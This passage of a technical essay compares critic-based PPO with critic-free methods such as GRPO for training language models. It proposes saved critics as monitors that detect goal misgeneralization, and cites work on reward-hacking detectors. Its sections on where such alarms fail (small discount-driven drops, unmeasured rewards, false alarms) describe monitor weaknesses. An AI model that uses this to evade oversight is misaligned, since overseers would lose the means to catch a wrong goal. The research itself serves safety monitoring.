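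When the actor and critic are separate networks, they share no internal features, so a researcher would have to find a coin feature in each torso and change the two one at a time. If the actor's torso had no such feature, that alone would explain why the policy ignores the coin.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. Langosco and colleagues examined how their CoinRun critic responded to images and tested the policy's behaviour separately. Garcin and colleagues compared the information in the actor's and critic's features but did not change any feature. Neither group reports how one internal change affects both the critic's value estimates and the policy's outputs in an agent with a misgeneralized goal, and it is unclear whether anyone else has measured this.

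## Language-model training with and without a critic

Developers train many recent language models without a critic, so these models have no value estimates to compare with the policy's behaviour. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that early systems for training language models on human feedback mostly used PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic alongside the policy. Open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed well without one.

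### A written answer as an episode

PPO treats each answer as an episode. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, when a reward model or a checker scores the whole text. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, while a checker might be a program that compares the final result with a known solution. Developers usually set the discount factor to 1.

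The critic, which papers on language models often call a value model, outputs an estimate after every token. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the right estimate is the probability that the current policy will go on to answer correctly. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), developers usually build the critic by copying the starting policy, or the reward model if there is one, and replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. This typically produces a separate network as large as the policy.

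A critic of this kind can give different parts of an answer different advantages. Suppose a model solves a problem in four steps and gets it wrong:

| Step | Estimate before the step | Estimate after the step | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | None (reward of 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

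At λ = 0, a step's advantage is the change in the estimated chance of success after that step, so the update makes the useful second step more likely even though the answer failed. At λ = 1, every step in this answer gets a negative advantage, and the second step gets credit only from other answers in which it led to success.

### Groups of answers in place of a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, gets its baseline from several answers to the same prompt:

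1. The current policy writes a group of G answers.
2. The checker or reward model gives each answer a reward, r_i.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ_r.
4. Every token in answer i gets the resulting advantage, and the policy's update proceeds much as in PPO.

The advantage is therefore

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_r

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and three are correct. The mean reward is 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong answer gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. If all eight answers had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

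Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups where nearly all answers earn the same reward. With one correct answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.331, and the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to avoid this.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others. In the example, the other seven answers include two correct ones if the answer in question is correct, so its baseline is 2/7, or 0.286. A wrong answer has a baseline of 3/7, or 0.429. The three methods give these advantages:

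| Method | Each of three correct answers | Each of five wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | +0.714 | −0.429 |

Leaving an answer out of its own baseline stops it from being partly compared with itself. In a group of eight answers, this multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 8/7, so both methods push the policy in the same direction.

All three methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. In the four-step example, the useful second step would get the same negative advantage as the mistake that followed it. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this effectively treats writing an answer as a single decision with a single reward.

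The group average is still a kind of value estimate, since it approximates the current policy's expected reward from the prompt, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note of RLOO's baseline. But it estimates the value of only one state, the prompt, and it is noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.375, the average of eight answers has a standard error of 0.17.

### Why developers dropped the critic

One reason developers trained language models without a critic was to save memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that a critic for a 7-billion-parameter policy needs 112 gigabytes, including the data its optimizer stores. The critic also needs its own training passes. Wei and colleagues add that developers found critic-free training simpler to implement and considered value estimates unreliable.

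Most published recipes now omit the critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) states that reasoning training has converged on replacing it with a baseline computed from several answers, and cites systems from Kimi and MiniMax among its examples. *S3AC* (2026) cites 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and the Intern-S2 team as evidence that critic-free methods are widely used. Laboratories with closed models mostly do not disclose their training algorithms, so the published recipes may not represent how the most capable models are trained.

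Critics had particular trouble with long answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where solutions need long chains of reasoning. The model's accuracy fell soon after training began, and its answers became much shorter. Yuan and colleagues traced the collapse to the critic.

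Yuan and colleagues had followed the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. Reward models learn to score complete answers, so this one gave low scores to unfinished text, and the critic's estimates rose as an answer got longer, whether or not the reasoning had improved. In PPO, each rise produces a positive TD error. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token and λ = 0.95, a token with hundreds of others after it gets a false advantage of about 0.020, while a token with ten such rises ahead gets about 0.008. They argue that favouring early tokens led the model to write shorter answers.

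Bootstrapping caused a further error during training. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the critic's target for a token 100 places before the end. The critic therefore learned the value of early text almost entirely from its own estimates of later text, which were also wrong.

### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues froze the policy and trained the critic on full returns from the policy's answers before PPO began, to correct the critic's starting values. During PPO, they kept λ at 1 for the critic's targets and used a lower λ for the actor's advantages. They call this method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

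On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. Pretraining the critic without separating the two settings of λ gave 29.4%. Ordinary PPO's poor result was therefore largely due to how the critic was initialized and trained. GRPO scored 35.8% on the same problems. With a longer text limit, VC-PPO led GRPO by 48.8% to 38.9% on AIME 2024, but GRPO was slightly ahead on a set of science questions.

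Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method by adjusting λ to the length of each answer, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α set to 0.05, λ is 0.99 for an answer of 2,000 tokens. The system scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO, a critic-free method trained from the same base model. Its score fell to 11% without the critic's pretraining, to 33% without separate settings of λ, and to 45% without the adjustment for length. Other changes also helped, including extra training on correct answers, so the lead over DAPO does not measure the critic's contribution alone.

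The formula for λ also suggests that the repaired critic contained useful information. In a 2,000-token answer, a token's advantage depends mainly on how the critic's estimate changes over roughly the next 100 tokens. The final reward has a weight of only about two billionths in the first token's advantage. The policy must therefore have learned its early reasoning from the critic's estimates or from the extra training on correct answers. Removing that extra training lowered the score by only 6 points.

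In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained separate actor and critic networks with PPO. They set both λ and the discount factor to 1, which removed bootstrapping and left the critic only as a baseline for full returns. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, close to the 47.0% that DeepSeek reported for a GRPO model from the same base, and needed a tenth as many training steps. The comparison is loose because the two models trained on different data.

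Hu and colleagues found that training was slower and less stable at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1. In contrast, Yuan and colleagues found that raising the actor's λ from 0.99 to 1 lowered the AIME score from 41.9% to 29.4%. Batch size may explain some of the difference. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 answers for each policy update, enough to average out much of the noise in full returns.

### How well critics judge partial answers

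Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked critics against sampled continuations, as Li and colleagues did. They trained DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model, on competition problems and had the policy write 256 continuations after individual reasoning steps. Early in training, only a small share of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the resulting success rate, but that share rose to about 65%. Some estimates were high even though the continuations almost never succeeded.

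In another test, the policy wrote five possible next steps from the same point, and the critic was scored on whether it gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, the critic's accuracy was close to the 20% expected by chance.

These critics nevertheless looked well trained by a standard measure. Their explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that their estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can get such a score just by recognizing easy problems. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 throughout every answer to an easy problem and 0.05 throughout every answer to a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, but it cannot rank two steps towards the same solution. It relies on the type of problem, which predicts the reward but isn't what earns it, as with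 the end wall in CoinRun.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorization was enough for the opening steps, which resemble the critic's training data, but that the critic generalized poorly to the more varied text that followed.

Shan and colleagues tested critics on a fixed policy, so the critics did not have to keep up with changes during training. They fitted critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to the values of an 8-billion-parameter model, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were not reliably more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds.

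They then built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving the partial answer a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The table shows how often each critic picked the best of several possible continuations:

| Number of candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
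| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic was better than chance here, but still picked the wrong one of two candidates about 40% of the time.

A more capable model was not automatically a better critic. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate the values, its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when it was given information about the policy. The reasoning critic, trained from an 8-billion-parameter model, had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 could presumably judge much of the mathematics, but an on-policy value also depends on the mistakes this policy is likely to make.

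Shan and colleagues attribute the ordinary critic's weakness partly to its design. The critic must produce a number in a single pass through a network of fixed depth, and theoretical results show that some value functions probably need more computation than this allows. Those results concern specially constructed tasks, so they do not establish that such a critic cannot estimate values in ordinary mathematics.

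Other researchers attribute critics' problems to training. *Unlocking the Critic* attributes their instability to optimization. *S3AC* notes that the starting policy produces few long, correct answers for the critic to learn from, and that a newly added value head can dominate the first updates. Training also partly explains the value flattening that Li and colleagues found, in which estimates barely change within an answer. The successful repairs support this explanation, but the reasoning critic's better rankings suggest that design matters too.

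*Unlocking the Critic* reports a test of how much a critic has learned, which involved freezing a critic from a PPO run on mathematics, calibrating its estimates, and continuing to train the policy with those estimates as the only reward. The policy first outperformed PPO with the real checker, then lost the gain. The critic's estimates were informative enough to improve the policy for a time, but were not a dependable substitute for the checker once the policy was training to maximize them.

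### When a critic makes training more efficient

A better critic may improve the policy only slightly. When Shan and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, its average accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems was 50.2% with GRPO, 49.9% with RLOO, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 51.9% with the reasoning critic. Each round of training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO.

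Comparisons like this one depend on the batch size, the number of answers or episodes in each policy update. Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to compare PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes. They measure how closely the update from a batch of size B points in the direction of the true policy gradient, using the cosine of the angle between them. On average, this is approximately

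c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment, c, is the cosine between the method's average update and the true gradient. A critic's errors can lower c, but a critic can also reduce the noise scale, ν, which measures how much updates vary from batch to batch. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but they cannot raise the resulting updates' alignment with the true gradient above c.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 answers per batch, the cosines are 0.50 for PPO and 0.37 for GRPO. They are equal at about 433 answers per batch. With 4,096 answers, they are 0.79 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

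The training runs broadly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16 answers, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On longer tasks, where a model typed commands into a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

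A critic can reduce total computation when each answer takes a lot of compute to produce. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. But at a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. Each terminal result comes from a single training run. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution or the tests used for grading, so a critic without it might have helped less.

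Critics may become more common again as developers train models on longer tasks. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO usually needed larger batches to catch up as tasks got longer, and they note that long tasks still tend to end in a single reward. *S3AC* reports that a 35-billion-parameter model trained with a critic and one answer per prompt kept its performance, while the critic-free methods in the paper declined after early gains.

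### What critic-free training removes

Training without a critic does not produce a network that estimates the future reward for each partial answer. GRPO and RLOO instead compute an average reward for each group of answers. That average applies only to one prompt and the version of the policy that answered it, and training does not use it after the update. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity from its samples. But a group statistic can provide an estimate for a new prompt only after the policy has answered it and the answers have been scored.

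The reward model or checker also remains. It shows what the designers rewarded more directly than a critic would, because it produced the rewards a critic would have learned from. It does not predict what the policy will do, and Yuan and colleagues found that a reward model's scores for unfinished answers can be misleading.

Developers can estimate the value of a partial answer without a trained critic by sampling continuations of it. A language model can continue from any text, whereas most game environments can only restart from the beginning. VinePPO, a method by Kazemnejad and colleagues, estimates the value of each step by averaging the rewards of nine continuations written by the policy. It outperformed PPO on both sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took longer, but for the 7-billion-parameter model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time.

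Sampling has limits too. With nine continuations, the standard error of the estimated chance of success is 0.17 when the true chance is one half. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that the estimates are unbiased only for the sampling procedure used, because feeding the text back into a model can differ from resuming the original computation. Sampling also needs a checker or reward model that works on the new prompts.

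The discarded critic often forecast the policy's success less accurately than developers can by sampling. But it also provided a second set of learned responses to compare with the policy, which sampling cannot do. In the corridor with the coin behind the agent, sampling would give only the accurate forecast of 0, while a coin-based critic's high estimate would show that part of the agent had learned to associate the coin with reward.

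It is unclear whether language-model critics contain this kind of information. The near-chance rankings make it seem unlikely, but they come from a difficult test. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so the five candidates may often have been almost equally good. Even when a candidate's true value is estimated from 256 continuations, the standard error can be 0.03, which is enough to misidentify the best of several close candidates. The critic that Gao and colleagues trained on household tasks was far more reliable when two actions differed clearly. A critic that misses small differences might still respond to a large one, such as when an answer is aimed at entirely the wrong goal.

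These experiments measured how well critics predicted success on problems that the policy attempted to answer correctly, with varying competence. None of them made a proxy conflict with the intended reward, so a critic could do well by following the same proxy as the policy.

Developers who trained without a critic could also fit one afterwards. Yuan and colleagues pretrain a critic on answers from a starting policy, and the same procedure would work for a finished policy, given prompts and a checker. But the new critic would learn only from the finished policy's answers. If the proxy and the reward rarely diverged in those answers, training would do little to teach the critic the difference.

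## Keeping a critic after training as evidence about the policy's goal

A PPO agent can act without its critic, so developers usually keep only the policy. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Don't throw away your value model!* that people who train language models with PPO rarely save or release the value model. Saved critics are probably even rarer now, because many developers no longer train a critic.

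Standard software makes it easy to lose the critic after training. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents a tool that trains language models with PPO and takes the policy and the value model as separate networks. The tool's upload function publishes the main model, which the documentation identifies as the policy. The documentation lists no setting for publishing the value model, so a developer who wanted to keep it would probably have to save it separately.

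One exception is Hu and colleagues, who published critics with 32 billion, 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters alongside the Open-Reasoner-Zero policies. Storage is not a serious obstacle to keeping a critic, since one with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In game agents with a shared torso, the value head is only a small output layer, and saving the whole network saves it too. This let researchers examine the critic of a published CoinRun agent.

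### Uses for a saved critic

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models to detect a misgeneralized goal, ideally before it becomes catastrophic. They add that developers would still have to work out how to retrain the model.

Before deployment, a developer could create new situations, run the saved critic on each, and investigate those with estimates outside the usual range. This takes one pass through the network per situation, and the agent doesn't have to act. After deployment, a program could read the critic's estimate after every action and raise an alarm when it falls. If someone measures the reward, the developer could also compare the estimates with the agent's returns.

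Critics can detect some kinds of bad output. Hu and colleagues report that their critic gave lower values to repetitive text. But repetitive answers occurred during training, so the critic could learn that they tended to fail. A misgeneralized goal is harder to detect because it shows up in situations that were rare or absent in training.

Naderi and colleagues argue that counterfactual tests of a critic could reveal unsafe shortcuts before they consistently influence behaviour. Their argument makes most sense during training, or for agents that use value estimates to choose actions. After PPO training, a shortcut found in the critic is informative about the policy only if the policy relies on the same shortcut.

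### A falling estimate as an alarm

Suppose the coin in the ten-cell corridor is in cell 1, and the agent starts in cell 3 and always steps right. A monitoring program calculates the TD error after every step. A critic that uses the distance to the coin outputs 9 in cell 3 and 8.1 in cell 4, so the TD error for the first step is

0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71

The table compares this critic with two others. The last step is from cell 9 into cell 10, where the episode ends without a reward.

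| Critic | Estimate in cell 3 | Estimate in cell 4 | TD error, first step | TD error, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses distance to the coin | 9 | 8.1 | −1.71 | −4.78 |
| Uses distance to the wall | 5.31 | 5.90 | 0 | −10 |
| Forecasts this policy accurately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the coin-based critic triggers the alarm on the first step, because its value estimate is wrong for this policy. The estimate of 9 would be correct if the agent were about to fetch the coin, but the agent has just moved away from it.

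The accurate critic never triggers this alarm, because the agent collects exactly what the critic predicts. The warning is the critic's low estimate, which is 0 in cell 3 instead of the usual 5.31. A program that flagged unusually low estimates would catch this before the agent moved, but it would also flag a corridor with no coin, where the agent has no reward to miss.

With the wall-based critic, both the opening estimate and the first TD error look normal. The first abnormal reading comes on the last step, when the agent has already gone the wrong way. By then, anyone measuring the reward would know that the agent had collected none.

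Over an episode, the discounted TD errors sum to the return minus the critic's initial value estimate. The totals are −9 for the coin-based critic, −5.31 for the wall-based critic and 0 for the accurate critic. A negative total shows that the agent earned less than the critic predicted, but the timing of the errors is better evidence of why. The coin-based critic's errors begin as soon as the agent turns away from the coin, while the wall-based critic's only error occurs at the wall.

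### Weak signals and false alarms

A policy that sometimes takes random actions will cause false alarms. In the ordinary corridor, with the coin in cell 10 and an accurate critic, a random step left from cell 5 has a TD error of −1.25, not much smaller in magnitude than the −1.71 from the misplaced coin. A running total of the errors separates the two cases better. After the random step, the agent resumes stepping right and the errors return to zero, so the total stays at −1.25. With the coin in cell 1 and a coin-based critic, the total reaches −4.63 after three steps.

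The discount factor matters even more. When an agent moves one step farther from the coin, a coin-based critic's estimate falls from V to γV, and the TD error is

γ(γV) − V = −(1 − γ²)V

A two-step delay in reaching the coin lowers the critic's estimate by 19% with γ = 0.9, but by only 0.2% with CoinRun's γ of 0.999, or about 0.02 for a coin worth 10. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that drop would also respond to every small error in the critic. Language-model developers usually set γ to 1, in which case delay alone has no effect. The alarm could still work if the agent couldn't return to the coin after passing it, for example because it had dropped off a ledge too high to climb. A critic that recognized this would lower its estimate by almost 10.

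The wall-based critic also makes no large final error in CoinRun, because reaching the end wall does not end the level when the coin is elsewhere. The agent can stand at the wall while the estimate stays high. If the estimate is 9.9, each step there has a TD error of about −0.01, and the program would have to add up hundreds of these errors to get a clear warning.

Developers also often don't measure the reward after deployment. A game awards points automatically, but a household robot may have nobody scoring its work. The monitoring program would then have to treat every reward as zero. In the ordinary corridor, it would compute a TD error of 0 − 10 = −10 for the agent's successful last step, the same as the wall-based critic's error when the coin is missing. The wall-based critic's only warning would therefore be useless, because the program could not tell success from failure at the end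 of the corridor.

The same problem would arise in Crafter, where the critic's estimate generally falls as the agent acquires tools and materials. When the TD error for making a pickaxe includes the reward, it can be close to zero, because the reward of 1 offsets the drop in estimated future reward. If the reward is left out, the falling estimate makes progress look like a mistake. Low opening estimates are easier to use in this respect because reading them requires no reward measurements.

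### Frozen, updated and newly trained critics

A developer can leave the critic as it was at the end of training, keep training it on new rewards, or train a new one on a fixed policy. In each row below, the coin is in cell 1, the agent is in cell 3, and the policy always steps right.

| Critic | Estimate in cell 3 | What it can show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 9, 5.31 or 0, depending on what it learned | What training taught the critic to associate with reward | Storage and one pass per reading |
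| Updated on new rewards | Moves towards 0 | How well the policy does in the new setting | Measured rewards and continued training |
| Newly trained on the original levels | Depends on the training run | Whether the original data determined the answer | The old environment, its rewards and a new training run |
| Newly trained on the moved-coin levels | 0 | Where the policy does and does not collect reward | Many new episodes with measured rewards |

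Only a frozen critic preserves evidence from the original training. Langosco and colleagues needed one to find that their CoinRun agent's value estimates stayed high at the end of the level when there was no coin there. If developers keep training the policy, the frozen critic's estimates describe an earlier version of it, so a mismatch may reflect ordinary learning since the critic was saved. For a language model with a critic of equal size, computing an estimate after every token also roughly doubles the computation.

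Updating the critic gradually destroys that evidence. Suppose a developer stores one value per cell for the wall-based critic and moves each estimate halfway towards its one-step target after every visit. In the first episode, the agent reaches cell 10 and receives nothing, so the estimate in cell 9 falls from 10 to 5. The estimate in cell 8 starts to fall in the second episode, and the estimate in cell 3 in the seventh. If the targets were full returns, the estimates in all visited cells would start to fall in the first episode. With either target, the estimates along the path eventually reach 0, as a coin-based critic's would. They are then accurate forecasts, but the developer can no longer tell from them which feature the critic used before.

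The early updates are more informative than the final estimates, since the drop from 10 to 5 in cell 9 shows where the old critic failed. A developer could keep a frozen copy of the critic and update a second copy. If the agent has a shared torso, the developer would have to leave the torso unchanged during these updates, because otherwise training the critic could change the policy too.

Training a new critic on the original levels brings back the original ambiguity, so the developer could train several and compare their value estimates with the coin in cell 1. Estimates of 9 and 5.31 from different runs would show that the training data did not determine the estimate there. Such disagreement would be a useful warning even if none of the new critics matched the original one. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because networks with similar inductive biases can all learn the same proxy.

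A new critic trained on levels where the coin has been moved mostly summarizes measured returns. It can combine results from similar levels, which helps when the developer has only a few episodes from each. But the developer can already see the agent run past the coin while collecting those episodes.

### Letting the critic guide the output

Instead of only watching the policy, a saved critic can help choose what it does. Liu and colleagues did this with language models in a method called PPO-MCTS. The policy proposes possible next tokens, the critic scores the resulting partial texts, and Monte Carlo tree search decides which continuations to examine further. At each branch, the search follows the token with the highest value of

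Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

Here Q(s, a) comes from the critic's estimates further down that branch, N(s) counts visits to the current text, N(s′) counts visits to the text with the new token added, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for tokens to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. After 50 of these searches, the program chooses a token according to how often the search visited each one, then starts again for the next token.

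In one task, the model had to continue a negative prompt with positive text, or a positive prompt with negative text. Liu and colleagues compared the search with ordinary sampling from the same policy, and with a program that used the critic to choose the best of 50 finished texts:

| Method | Positive text when requested | Negative text when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
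| Critic chooses from 50 finished texts | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 91.1% |

Four times as much PPO training did not match the search either. In a second task, the search reduced a measure of the most toxic continuation from 0.188 to 0.124. The gains were smaller on question answering, where average accuracy rose from 58.7% to 59.1%, and for a chatbot, whose average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75.

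These results suggest that the critic contained information the policy was not using. They don't show how much, because the search used the real reward whenever it reached the end of a text. The second row of the table is also puzzling, because choosing from 50 finished texts should have helped a great deal if the critic could reliably recognize those with the right sentiment.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's critic with the reward model, the average reward fell to 1.70, slightly below that of the policy alone. This is consistent with reward models' difficulty scoring unfinished text. When they kept the critic but looked only one token ahead, the average reward was 0.89, which weakens the case for an alarm that relies on small differences between successive estimates. But the one-token method also chose among the policy's ten most likely tokens by critic score alone, which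 may explain some of the drop.

Liu and colleagues estimate that search slows generation by a factor of up to twice the number of searches per token, so 50 searches per token could make it 100 times slower. Reusing parts of the search tree reduces this slowdown. They also warn that search could lead a model to produce harmful text that the policy alone would have avoided, especially if someone has tampered with the critic.

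None of their tasks made a proxy conflict with the reward. In the moved-coin corridor, the outcome would depend on what the critic had learned. In a one-step search from cell 3, a coin-based critic scores a step left at 9 and a step right at 7.29, so it would turn the agent towards the coin. A wall-based critic scores them at 4.30 and 5.31 and would send the agent the wrong way. An accurate critic scores both at 0 and gives no guidance. Liu and colleagues consider it an advantage that a PPO critic is specific to its policy, but here that specificity would prevent the critic from correcting the policy. A two-step search that used the real reward would find the coin with any of the three critics.

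### Tests of other warning signals

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a critic's estimates can reveal that a policy is pursuing the wrong goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues came closest when they let a CoinRun agent ask for help. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins chose the action.

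Trinh and colleagues tried five signals from the policy's output, including the probability of its most likely action and the entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over actions. They set the thresholds using the signals' values on ordinary levels. For example, the agent might ask for help when its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile of those values. They also tried an anomaly detector trained on ordinary levels, using either the images or the policy network's last features before its output.

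The agent collected the coin more often with every method than it did without help. But asking for help equally often at random times worked significantly better than using any of the five signals from the policy's output, and about as well as using the anomaly detector. With those five signals, the agent mostly asked for help at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. Tests of such signals therefore need a comparison with random requests, because help can improve the score even when the signal detects nothing about the goal.

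They then trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the images and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when it was not. The other received the original agent's features and asked 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without one. It seemed to ask near ledges instead, where coins often lay.

Research on reward hacking has measured error rates more systematically. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors they had built on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors found 81.7% of the reward-hacking episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were reward hacking. The researchers chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

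None of these detectors uses a critic, and two compare the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective. Shihab and colleagues looked for agents that exploit a flawed reward, whereas the CoinRun agent fails even though its reward is correct. One of their detectors needs no reward and flags unusual sequences of three actions, but it would probably miss the CoinRun agent, which runs and jumps past a displaced coin much as it does in ordinary levels.

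### A direct test

A test of critics as detectors could use PPO agents in CoinRun. The researchers would place the coin randomly in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 10% of training levels, to give some critics a chance to learn to track it, and would use both shared and separate networks. Ten random seeds for each combination would give 100 agents, some of which should learn to fetch the coin and could serve as controls. Even if none of the ten critics in a group tracked the coin, the true proportion could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

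Each agent would then play 1,000 new levels of each of four types:

- ordinary levels, with the coin at the end
- levels with the coin within reach but off the agent's usual route
- levels with no coin
- ordinary levels with unfamiliar backgrounds or harder obstacles

The researchers would label every episode from the agent's behaviour alone. Passing a reachable coin and continuing to the end of the level would count as pursuing the wrong goal, while dying or getting stuck would count as a failure of capability. The researchers could confirm that each coin was reachable by running an agent trained with randomly placed coins.

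They would freeze the critics and test two signals, an unusually low opening estimate and a running total of TD errors. The program would not receive the reward, as would often be true in deployment. They would compare these signals with random alarms at the same rate, the entropy of the policy's actions, an image-based anomaly detector, and a critic from another training run. If the other critic worked just as well, the signal would probably reflect something general about the levels rather than what this agent had learned.

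The researchers would set each threshold so that 5% of ordinary levels triggered an alarm. With 1,000 levels, the standard error of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points. For each signal, they would report how many wrong-goal episodes it missed and how often it triggered an alarm in successful episodes, capability failures and levels without a coin. They would also record whether the alarm came before the agent passed the coin, since an alarm at the end wall would have the same weakness that Trinh and colleagues found.

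These rates are more useful than the share of alarms that are correct, because that share depends on how common wrong-goal episodes are. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of wrong-goal episodes and 5% of the others. If one episode in five involves the wrong goal, 80% of alarms are correct, but if only one in a thousand does, fewer than 2% of alarms are correct.

A good detection rate would not identify the policy's goal. To identify it, the researchers would move the coin and the wall separately in the levels that triggered alarms, and compare how the critic's estimates and the agent's route changed. Researchers could run a similar test in language models with the published Open-Reasoner-Zero critics, but they would first have to find or create a proxy that one of the policies follows instead of the correct answer.
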